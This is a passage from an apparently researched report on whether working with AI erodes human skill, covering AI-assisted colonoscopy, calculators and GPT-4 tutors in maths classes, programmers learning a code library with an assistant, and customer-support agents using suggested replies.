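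Budzyń and colleagues raised a different doubt about the trials. If working with AI makes doctors worse without it, then the unaided group in a trial does not fairly represent ordinary practice. In Poland, the detection rate was 28.4 percent before doctors worked with AI. Afterward, it was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it. Comparing only the two later rates would make AI look like a success, even though detection with AI was still below the original rate.

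One way to avoid this problem is to compare whole hospitals, so that doctors in the comparison group never use the AI and their results can't be affected by exposure to it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) did this in the health system for US military veterans, where 42 randomly chosen facilities received the AI and 97 did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with the AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those without it. With more than 334,000 colonoscopies, this is by far the largest of these studies.

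It is also the most useful for judging the trade-off, because it counted every colonoscopy at the facilities with AI, including those in which the doctor left the AI off. Patients as a group did better on this measure, whether or not the doctors' unaided ability changed. Dominitz and colleagues could not tell whether it had, since they had no record of which procedures used the AI.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

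A simple calculation shows how much use of the AI it takes to make up for a loss of unaided detection. Let *u*₀ be the detection rate before the AI arrived, *u*₁ the unaided rate afterwards, *a* the rate with AI, and *p* the share of procedures in which the AI is available. Overall detection is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *u*₁

which is the same as *u*₁ + *p*(*a* − *u*₁). Patients as a whole are worse off than before if this comes to less than *u*₀, which happens when

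*p* < (*u*₀ − *u*₁) / (*a* − *u*₁).

The numerator is the fall in the detection rate without AI since before AI was introduced. The denominator is the current difference between the detection rates with and without AI. With the Polish rates of 28.4 percent before and 22.4 percent after, and 34 percent for detection with AI, the threshold is 6.0 / 11.6, or about 52 percent. A clinic that had AI for fewer than about half of its procedures would find fewer adenomas than if it had never bought it.

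The 34 percent is the Polish starting rate increased by a fifth, the gain found in the device's own trial. The table adds two gains from other trials, in percentage points, to the same starting rate. The smaller gain comes from a trial by Karsenti and colleagues, which found rates of 37.5 percent with AI and 33.7 percent without it, according to Maas and colleagues.

| Source of the gain from AI | Detection with AI | Share of procedures needed to break even |
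|---|---|---|
| 21 pooled trials (8.1 points) | 36.5% | 43% |
| Trial of the device used in Poland (about a fifth) | 34% | 52% |
| Karsenti's trial (3.8 points) | 32.2% | 61% |
| What the Polish clinics actually achieved | 25.3% | No share is enough |

In the last row, *a* is below *u*₀, so the formula gives a threshold above 100 percent. Even a clinic that used the AI for every patient would find fewer adenomas than it used to. The Polish clinics used the AI in 53 percent of procedures in the second period. Overall detection fell to 24.0 percent, but it would have stayed almost the same if the AI had raised detection to 34 percent in those procedures.

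The threshold depends at least as much on how far doctors' unaided detection rate fell as on which trial is used. It is 22 percent if the rate fell by 1.6 points and 65 percent if it fell by 10.5 points, the two ends of the confidence interval. If the rate did not fall, as the Japanese and Norwegian results suggest, any use of the AI helps as long as doctors find more with it than without it.

The formula treats the unaided rate as fixed, but it probably depends on how often doctors use the AI. A doctor who uses it once a month has little chance to start relying on it. Intermediate use may be worst, because doctors would have the AI often enough to change how they look for adenomas and work without it often enough for that change to matter. The average can also hide a worse result for some patients. If a clinic used AI in 80 percent of procedures, it would detect adenomas in 31.7 percent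 of patients overall, comfortably more than before, but the rate among those examined without AI would fall to 22.4 percent.

A point of detection gained from AI may also not be worth as much as a point lost through inattention. Henry and East argue that the detection rate predicts later cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining. AI can raise the rate by highlighting tiny adenomas without making the inspection more thorough. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a trial at hospitals with high detection rates, found that the extra adenomas detected with AI were mostly very small. Doctors detected about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, with AI as without it. But the Polish doctors' unaided detection of advanced adenomas also hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before they worked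 with AI to 0.063 after. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI, and many of those doctors may miss without it after getting used to it, could therefore be growths that would never have caused harm.

Counting the cancers patients develop after colonoscopy would settle the matter, but there is little data so far. In a 2026 conference study by Butt, Karna and colleagues, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11 percent of patients developed colorectal cancer between six and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent before it. The lower rate is encouraging, but the study compares two eras and doesn't isolate the patients whose doctors used AI.

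### What doctors fear and what they do

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skills. Endoscopists who have used the AI seem calmer. Of 124 in the veterans' study, 78 percent liked it and only a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast may mean little. Worry is also a poor guide to skill loss, since the accountants were comfortable until they lost their software.

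How doctors use the AI is more informative. About three-quarters of the veterans' endoscopists said they used it in more than 80 percent of screening and follow-up examinations, above every attainable threshold in the table. Others hardly use it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers tended to respond to every box, while those in mid-career looked for themselves and used the AI as a second check. Most of the oldest had stopped using it because of false alarms, which numbered 26 or 27 per examination in some studies. Thirteen interviews are limited evidence, but they suggest that the doctors who rely on the AI most are those with the least skill of their own.

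For trainees, the danger is never-skilling, or failing to learn to work without AI in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas. It called the effect on how well they later perform alone the priority question for research. That will be awkward to study, because a trainee who practises on a patient without AI may miss an adenoma that the AI would have marked, whereas pilots can practise without the autopilot safely in a simulator. Barkun and colleagues nonetheless recommend that young doctors learn both with and without AI.

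Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked Rosenbluth whether any of this matters. The stethoscope made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete, and few patients would want them back. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, replied that AI is different because people need to supervise it over the long term. A program may perform worse as equipment and patients change after its training. A clinic can notice this only if some of its doctors can still find the adenomas the program has stopped marking.

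## Calculators and chatbots in mathematics classes

A pupil's wrong sum harms nobody, unlike a trainee endoscopist's mistake, so researchers can give a machine to some pupils but not others and then test everyone without it. They have done this with pocket calculators since the 1970s and, more recently, with chatbots. The calculator is the usual example of a machine that took over mental work without doing any damage.

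### What calculators did to arithmetic

In 1974, when the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics first encouraged calculators in classrooms, a basic model cost nearly $50. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that almost every home had a calculator within a few years, but that in the early 1980s fewer than a fifth of elementary school teachers let pupils use them in mathematics lessons. *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times article, describes parents and teachers who feared that children would never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and supporters who said that the calculator freed children to think about how to solve a problem. The supporters' argument is Whitehead's, applied to people who are still learning arithmetic.

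*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 529 measured effects from 79 research reports. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the findings as an article in 1986. Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching became better at paper-and-pencil exercises and problems than pupils who had not used them. They also liked mathematics more and had more confidence in their ability. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills.

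Ellington updated this work with 53 later studies and looked separately at tests that allowed calculators and tests that did not. Pupils who had learned with calculators did better on tests that allowed them, in every grade and at every level of ability. On tests without calculators, weaker pupils in all grades and average pupils in high school also improved at paper-and-pencil work. Calculators made no difference to these skills for the strongest pupils, or for average pupils up to eighth grade.

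The size of the benefit also depends on whether the test allows calculators. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) compared the two kinds of study for computation alone. In 13 studies that allowed calculators in the test, the average gain was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to put a typical calculator user ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. In 15 studies that did not allow them, the gain was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Calculators therefore had no noticeable effect, good or bad, on how well pupils computed without them.

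This reassuring result applies to classes that went on teaching arithmetic. Both groups in these studies followed the same curriculum, one with calculators and one without, so the studies can't show what happens when a school teaches less written arithmetic because pupils have calculators. There is also little evidence about young children. Fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's 2003 article included pupils in fourth grade or below, and she advised limiting calculators in those years to experiments and learning concepts. She found too few studies with delayed tests to say whether pupils retained their skills. A later review by the Education Endowment Foundation, *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, similarly concluded that calculators help if teachers also teach mental methods. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths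 teaching* reports that the same review advised that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day.

### The skill that schools gave up

Many American schools began to teach less written arithmetic. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended spending less time on paper-and-pencil computation. By 2000 all but two states had modelled their standards on the Council's, according to Loveless, and publishers had rewritten their textbooks to match.

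Loveless looked for the effects in a national test that had hardly changed since 1973. He picked out the questions that asked for plain computation without a calculator. Scores on these mostly rose between 1982 and 1990, then mostly fell between 1990 and 1999. Among 17-year-olds, the share of correct answers on fractions rose from 66.9 percent to 75.8 percent, then fell to 55.5 percent. Nine-year-olds got worse at all four operations in the 1990s, and by 1999 they answered only 42.5 percent of the multiplication questions correctly. The one exception was percentages, where older pupils improved in the same decade.

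The fall was also uneven. White 17-year-olds lost nearly 18 percentage points on fractions in the 1990s, while black 17-year-olds lost more than 33.

Calculators were already in nearly every home in the 1980s, when scores were rising, so their availability alone can't explain the fall. The change in teaching is a more likely cause, although the figures only show that the fall came after it. The figures are also based on few questions, between 11 and 19 for each age group.

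Hardly anyone noticed because few people were measuring arithmetic skill. The newer national test, whose results got most of the attention, had no separate score for arithmetic and let fourth-graders use a calculator on more than a third of the questions. Most adults also had little reason to miss the skill. A calculator is cheap and reliable, and a person who knows roughly what the answer should be can catch a mistyped number.

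A pupil who is about to start algebra has more to lose by relying on a calculator. Someone who can add 1/2 and 1/3 on paper has a rule that also works for 1/*x* and 1/*y*, whereas a basic calculator gives 0.8333 for the first sum and cannot compute the second. The mathematicians who objected to the 1989 standards argued that written methods prepare pupils for harder mathematics in this way. Ellington found too little data in the calculator studies to say whether pupils could apply their skills to new material, so those studies could not test the argument.

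### An exam after practising with GPT-4

The most informative classroom experiment with a chatbot took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) covers nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes across three grades. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, together covering about 15 percent of the term's mathematics.

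In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. The students then worked through practice problems, and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to take both seriously.

The classes differed only in the practice period. One group had their textbooks and notes. Another also had an open chatbot, much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's model GPT-4. The last group had a guided tutor that ran on the same model with more detailed instructions. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to these groups, and the school had already placed students in classrooms at random. Adding the study's estimated effects to the average of the textbook group gives these scores out of 100:

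| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only textbooks, though the true loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The tutor group scored almost the same as the textbook group.

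A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the open chatbot was helping. Students who had used it did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it.

The students with the open chatbot learned less from a practice period than their classmates did, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. GPT-4 was also weak at mathematics by current standards. The researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right 51 percent of the time. Current models would get nearly all of them right, so a student who copied from one today would have a much higher practice score without practising any more.

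### Why the tutor prevented the loss without producing a gain

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions that both chatbots received for one problem, finding the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The open chatbot's short instructions told GPT-4 to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. The chatbot therefore usually gave the answer when a student typed "What is the answer?", which was the most common message.

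The tutor's instructions barred GPT-4 from giving the full solution, even if the student tried to override them. Before helping, it had to ask what the student had done so far. It then had to start with as little information as possible and give more only if the student was still stuck. If a student gave only the right answer, it had to ask for an explanation. The instructions also contained the correct solution, which is to find the slope of the first line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have the same slope, and write the equation of a line with that slope through the given point. Teachers had added likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2, and a suitable response to each.

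The tutor therefore differed from the open chatbot in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had the correct ones. The experiment did not test these differences separately, but other evidence suggests that withholding answers mattered more. When GPT-4 made a reasoning error on a practice problem, students with the open chatbot did worse on that problem, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that they did worse on the matching exam problem. If the errors had misled them, their exam scores should have been lower too. Arithmetic errors also lowered students' practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors much easier to spot. The most likely explanation is that students were copying without reading closely.

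Students who used the tutor sent it more messages and more often tried the problem themselves. That explains why they did not fall behind, but not why doing so much better in practice taught them nothing measurable. This is probably partly because their practice scores measured the student and the tutor together. The tutor confirmed right answers and pointed out wrong ones, so students could keep correcting their work until it was right, which no one could do in the exam. The textbook group also worked through the same problems, using notes from a lesson they had just heard. They got far more wrong, but they did a similar kind of thinking.

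A tutor may add more when students would otherwise have less help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) studied 274 people and found that those who practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who had no help. The Turkish students without AI, by contrast, had a teacher, a textbook and notes.

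### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who have used a chatbot also give up sooner. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, such as 5/6 − 1/3 and (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and then three more. Some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, with the solutions already supplied so that its answers were correct. It disappeared without warning before the last three.

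Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI answered 57 percent correctly and skipped 20 percent, compared with 74 percent and 11 percent for those who had worked alone.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not fair. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from the AI. This removed 26 percent of the people who worked alone and only 3 percent of those with AI, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

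The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. It also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed when the AI was, so that both groups lost something. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 percent for people who had used AI and 77 percent for those who had not). The gap in skipping shrank to three points, small enough to be due to chance. Much of the first experiment's result was therefore probably an artefact. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, the gaps were larger again. People who had used AI answered 76 percent correctly and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent for those who had not.

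How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access to it said they mainly asked for answers, 27 percent asked for hints or explanations, and 12 percent did not use it.

| Use of the AI in the second experiment | Correct afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but did not use it | 89% | 7% |
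| Did not have it | 77% | 7% |

Because people chose for themselves how to use the AI, these results don't establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful. In the third row, those who ignored the AI did 12 points better than those who never had it. The AI can't have taught them anything, so they were presumably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with, even though the easy pretest found no significant difference between the groups. Some of the answer-seekers' poor results may likewise reflect who they were.

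The skipping is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They may be right, but someone who has just lost a useful tool, and will be paid the same either way, might skip a problem out of annoyance. The test came immediately after the AI disappeared, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

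### Telling people what they had handed over

A tutor that gives guidance instead of answers protects learning only if people don't get the answers from an ordinary chatbot. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) therefore left the answers available and tried to persuade people not to ask for them. In August 2026 they gave 704 British adults ten fraction problems to practise on, then six to solve alone. One group had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only when explicitly asked.

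The participants with AI were in four groups. One group got feedback after each practice problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. The feedback never included advice to use the AI less. The second group played for points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the full answer. The third group got both feedback and points, and the fourth got neither.

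The feedback seems to have worked. It roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no effect) and raised their odds of solving each test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The changes look smaller as percentages. People who got the feedback asked for full answers on about 12 percent of the problems, compared with about 16 percent without it, and they got 66 percent of the test right instead of 60 percent.

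This evidence is promising but weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for the test result runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it just includes no effect. Maier and colleagues counted the result as significant because they had decided in advance to test only for an improvement. That choice is legitimate, but it sets an easier standard. As with the Turkish tutor, people who got the feedback did about as well as they would have without AI. Those who got the feedback alone scored 67 percent, and those who never had the assistant scored 65 percent.

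The points had no detectable effect on requests for answers or on test scores. People playing for points consulted the assistant less often overall, but when they did, they still mostly asked for the full answer. The points gave them a reason to avoid the AI but did not help them see which requests were depriving them of practice.

Access to the assistant alone did not measurably lower test scores in this study. People who had it without feedback or special points scored 62 percent, three percentage points below those without AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues think this is because people had to ask explicitly for full answers, and only 39 percent of that group ever did. The study was too small to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment.

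### The step that a lesson is meant to teach

A calculator carries out an operation the pupil has already chosen. In the problem about parallel lines, it can add 3 and 4/3, but the pupil has to know that parallel lines have the same slope. A chatbot can take the whole question and return the equation. In a lesson on parallel lines, the calculator does arithmetic the pupil learned years earlier, while the chatbot also does the reasoning the teacher is trying to teach.

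If this is why calculators did so little harm, a chatbot should be harmless too when the pupil still does the step that matters. The guided tutor's result is consistent with this, since its students did not fall behind even though it ran on the same model as the open chatbot. The adults who asked Liu's chatbot for hints also kept up with those who worked alone, though they had chosen to use it that way.

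Calculators can be expected to do harm when arithmetic is the lesson. Hembree's finding of harm in fourth grade fits this only partly, because children also learn arithmetic in the grades just before and after, where he found none. The fourth-grade result could also be chance, since it was one grade among many. Loveless's figures for the 1990s are consistent with the idea that pupils get worse at written arithmetic when schools stop making them do it.

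Liu's experiments suggest that the type of machine matters less than which work it takes over. Many school calculators have a fraction key and could have solved the same problems as GPT-5. A pupil who used that key throughout a lesson on fractions would miss the same practice as one who asked a chatbot.

Bastani and colleagues also point out that calculators are reliable, while ChatGPT often gave wrong answers. This can't be the main reason people learn less with a chatbot, because those who used Liu's chatbot did worse afterwards even though it had the correct solutions. Programmers who learned a code library called Trio with AI help also did worse on a later test. Wrong answers are a separate problem, because a student who has not learned the step has no good way to spot them. The Turkish students copied from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

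The explanation does not account for why people gave up sooner in the reading experiment. Pupils who learned with calculators came to like mathematics more and had more confidence in their ability. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to type in, and may reasonably feel that the solution is their own. It would be useful to know whether users of a guided tutor feel the same, but the Turkish exam did not measure how soon students gave up.

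## Programmers and customer-support agents who learn with AI

People at work usually learn while finishing something that a customer or manager is waiting for, rather than by doing exercises as pupils do. They can hand the task to an AI, deliver it on time and not notice what they failed to learn. Two studies of learning at work found opposite effects. Programmers who used an AI assistant with an unfamiliar code library understood it less well afterwards, while customer-support staff who had worked with AI suggestions seem to have stayed faster without them.

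### Learning a code library in 35 minutes

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

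Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Then they all took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors in Trio code, work out what a piece of code does, and understand the ideas behind the library.

The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), and a gap that large would be unlikely if the AI had made no difference (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 in the summary.

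In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Anthropic expects AI to save more time on familiar or repetitive work.

The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had more errors to fix, a median of three compared with one. They learned how Trio works by fixing some of these errors. For example, a programmer who leaves out "await" when calling certain functions gets a warning that the function never ran, and has to learn what "await" does to fix the problem. The assistant's code mostly worked the first time, so the people who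 used it missed this lesson.

Unlike the Turkish students who practised with a chatbot, the programmers who used AI had some idea that they were learning less. They rated their own learning lower than the programmers without AI rated theirs, and a few wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

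| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI check and fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
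| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people who relied on the AI to write or repair their code averaged 33 percent on the quiz. The 12 who used it to understand what they were doing averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers who had no AI.

The people who kept sending their code back for repair made between five and 15 requests each, yet they were the slowest and lowest-scoring group. They asked whether the code worked, but rarely why. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write the code, as the delegators did, but then asked it questions about what it had written. Retyping the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

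These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so Anthropic doesn't say that asking for explanations caused the better scores. More skilled or motivated programmers may simply ask more about concepts. If so, they should have scored clearly higher than the people without AI, whose average of 67 percent included weak programmers as well as strong ones, but their scores were not much higher. Even the ways of using AI that seem to preserve learning may therefore have reduced how much these people learned, and this comparison wouldn't show it.

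### Longer delays and coding agents

The experiment took about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a week later. They were paid a flat fee, told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to learn Trio for its own sake. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior. Participants with AI scored lower than those without it at every level of experience.

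*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later experiment with 55 programming students. Students with AI scored 89 percent on the coding tasks, compared with 69 percent for those without it. On a quiz about the work, the students with AI scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. This was perhaps partly because they spent less time on the work. On one task they averaged 5.9 minutes, while the students without AI averaged 11.4.

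Shen and Tamkin's assistant only answered questions in a chat window, but many programmers now use AI agents that edit code directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to leave people knowing even less. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), where 54 computer science students built a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, which the students had to adapt.

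The students with the agent finished faster and their games worked better, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.80). Everyone then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The former agent users did slightly better at this, apparently because they started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how good the first version was, the agent users did worse. Understanding was lowest among students who pasted in their prompts and accepted every edit automatically. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

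This experiment measured how well people knew a program they had just made, while the Trio quiz measured knowledge they could use in other programs. Programmers need both kinds of knowledge, and a whole team can lose its knowledge of a program it made.

### Suggested replies for support staff

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 human customer-support agents as an AI assistant was introduced. The study was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, helped small American businesses with problems in their payroll and accounting software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the issue.

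The assistant ran on an early GPT model that its makers had trained further on the firm's chats, with the best workers' chats labeled. It followed each conversation and suggested what to write next or which technical document to consult. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them.

The firm couldn't train everyone to use the assistant at once, so workers on the same team got it in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Workers in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer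 service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found the largest gains among the weakest workers. These workers followed the AI's suggestions most often, 39 percent of the time compared with 18 percent for the strongest.

New workers with the assistant reached 2.5 solved problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. A worker who pastes in good replies will solve more problems whether or not they learn anything, so these results don't show that the assistant sped up learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided the phrase "learning curve" for this reason.

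With the AI assistant, the best workers solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were a little less satisfied. Yet these workers followed its suggestions more and more. The assistant had learned from people like them, so if they stop working out their own answers, later versions will have fewer good new answers to learn from, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this during the study.

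### What happened when the suggestions stopped

The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take. The share of chats without any suggestions, normally 30 to 40 percent, rose to almost 100 percent.

An outage like this is a natural experiment because it removes the AI for reasons unrelated to any worker's performance. Managers didn't choose who would lose it, and workers couldn't prepare. Customers kept writing in, so the outage showed how people did their real job without AI. If the assistant had only been doing the work for them, their speed should have dropped at once to what it was before they had it.

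Workers who had used the assistant for only one month were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it. After three months, those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start were faster even when it was down. Those who mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, however long they had had the assistant.

Outages are rare, however, and the estimates are noisy. Compared with before the assistant was introduced, chats were 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working and 15 to 25 percent shorter when it wasn't. The larger drop during outages is probably because those chats were different, perhaps easier, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest, and not because workers did better without the AI. We therefore can't tell what share of the improvement workers kept when the assistant was down.

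The firm's records also showed only how long each chat took, not whether the problem was solved, so a shorter chat could mean that the worker understood the problem sooner or hurried the customer along. And the workers who followed the suggestions most closely may have been fast learners anyway.

People may also get faster over several months through ordinary experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on how to measure deskilling, lists experience, changes in the cases people handle, and changes in their resources as things that can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for time in the job in their main estimates, which helps, but such adjustments are never perfect.

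An outage of a few hours also can't show how people would manage after months without the assistant. The comparison was with each worker's own speed before the AI arrived. Someone who had the assistant from their first day has no earlier speed to compare, so the result provides little evidence about never-skilling.

### Why the two results differ

Tsipursky (2026) suggests in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the difference lies in what people have to do with the AI's advice. A support worker revises a reply, sends it and sees how the customer reacts, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. He adds that nobody has tested this explanation by random assignment across such studies. The two settings also differ in several other ways.

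| | Programmers learning Trio | Support workers |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gave them | Anything they asked for, including finished code | One suggested reply at a time |
| What they had to do with it | Nothing more, if the code ran | Decide whether to use it, then deal with the customer's answer |
| How often they did the task | Two tasks in one sitting | Hundreds of chats over months |
| Why they might want to learn | A flat fee, so little reason | Bonuses for fast, successful chats |
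| How researchers measured learning | A quiz on understanding | The length of chats during outages |

Since everything in the table changes at once, comparing these two studies can't show which difference matters. Other experiments can separate some of them.

The best evidence is about what the AI gives people. Balepur and colleagues randomly gave students either finished edits or short examples to adapt, with the same task and questions for both groups. The students with examples understood far more. The Turkish mathematics experiment supports this, since the open chatbot harmed students' learning and the tutor that withheld answers did not. Neither experiment shows whether seeing an example or having to work with it helps more, because people who got only an example always had to finish the work themselves. Typing alone doesn't seem to be enough, judging by the programmers who retyped the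 AI's code.

This also helps explain why support workers who followed the AI more closely learned more, while programmers who leaned on it most learned least. A suggested reply is closer to a worked example than to a finished product. The worker who sends it still has to help the customer and finds out within a minute or so whether it was a good reply, whereas a programmer whose pasted code runs correctly has nothing left to do. Even the support workers who used the AI most got plenty of practice without it, because about a third of chats came without suggestions, and workers on average used only 38 percent of the suggestions they got.

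Repetition may also matter. The support workers averaged more than 700 chats each after they got the assistant, and their improvement during outages was slight after one month and clearer after three. But they gained experience with the assistant and practice at the job at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects using the outages. Nobody has had a group of Trio learners continue for three months. They might catch up as they meet the same ideas again, or they might hand over more to the AI, as four of them did between the first and second tasks.

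One experiment suggests that repetition isn't essential. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a single session, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain persisted a week later. Their essays were hardly any better while they had AI, but when everyone wrote without it a week later, theirs were better in style and relevance. This later improvement was larger among students who had used the AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write text. Because the AI took over some of the writing, students spent more of their time reading and searching for information, which was the learning that the tests measured. The Trio assistant, by contrast, would do the very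 task the quiz tested if asked.

How researchers measure learning also matters, though it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. A support worker can learn phrases that calm customers without knowing why they work, and those phrases would still shorten chats during an AI outage. A programmer may be unable to explain Trio but still be able to write another timer. In Balepur's experiment, students who used agents understood much less of their code but were no worse at extending it, because they had a better starting point. If the support workers had taken a quiz, or the programmers had done a third task without AI, the two studies' results might conflict less.

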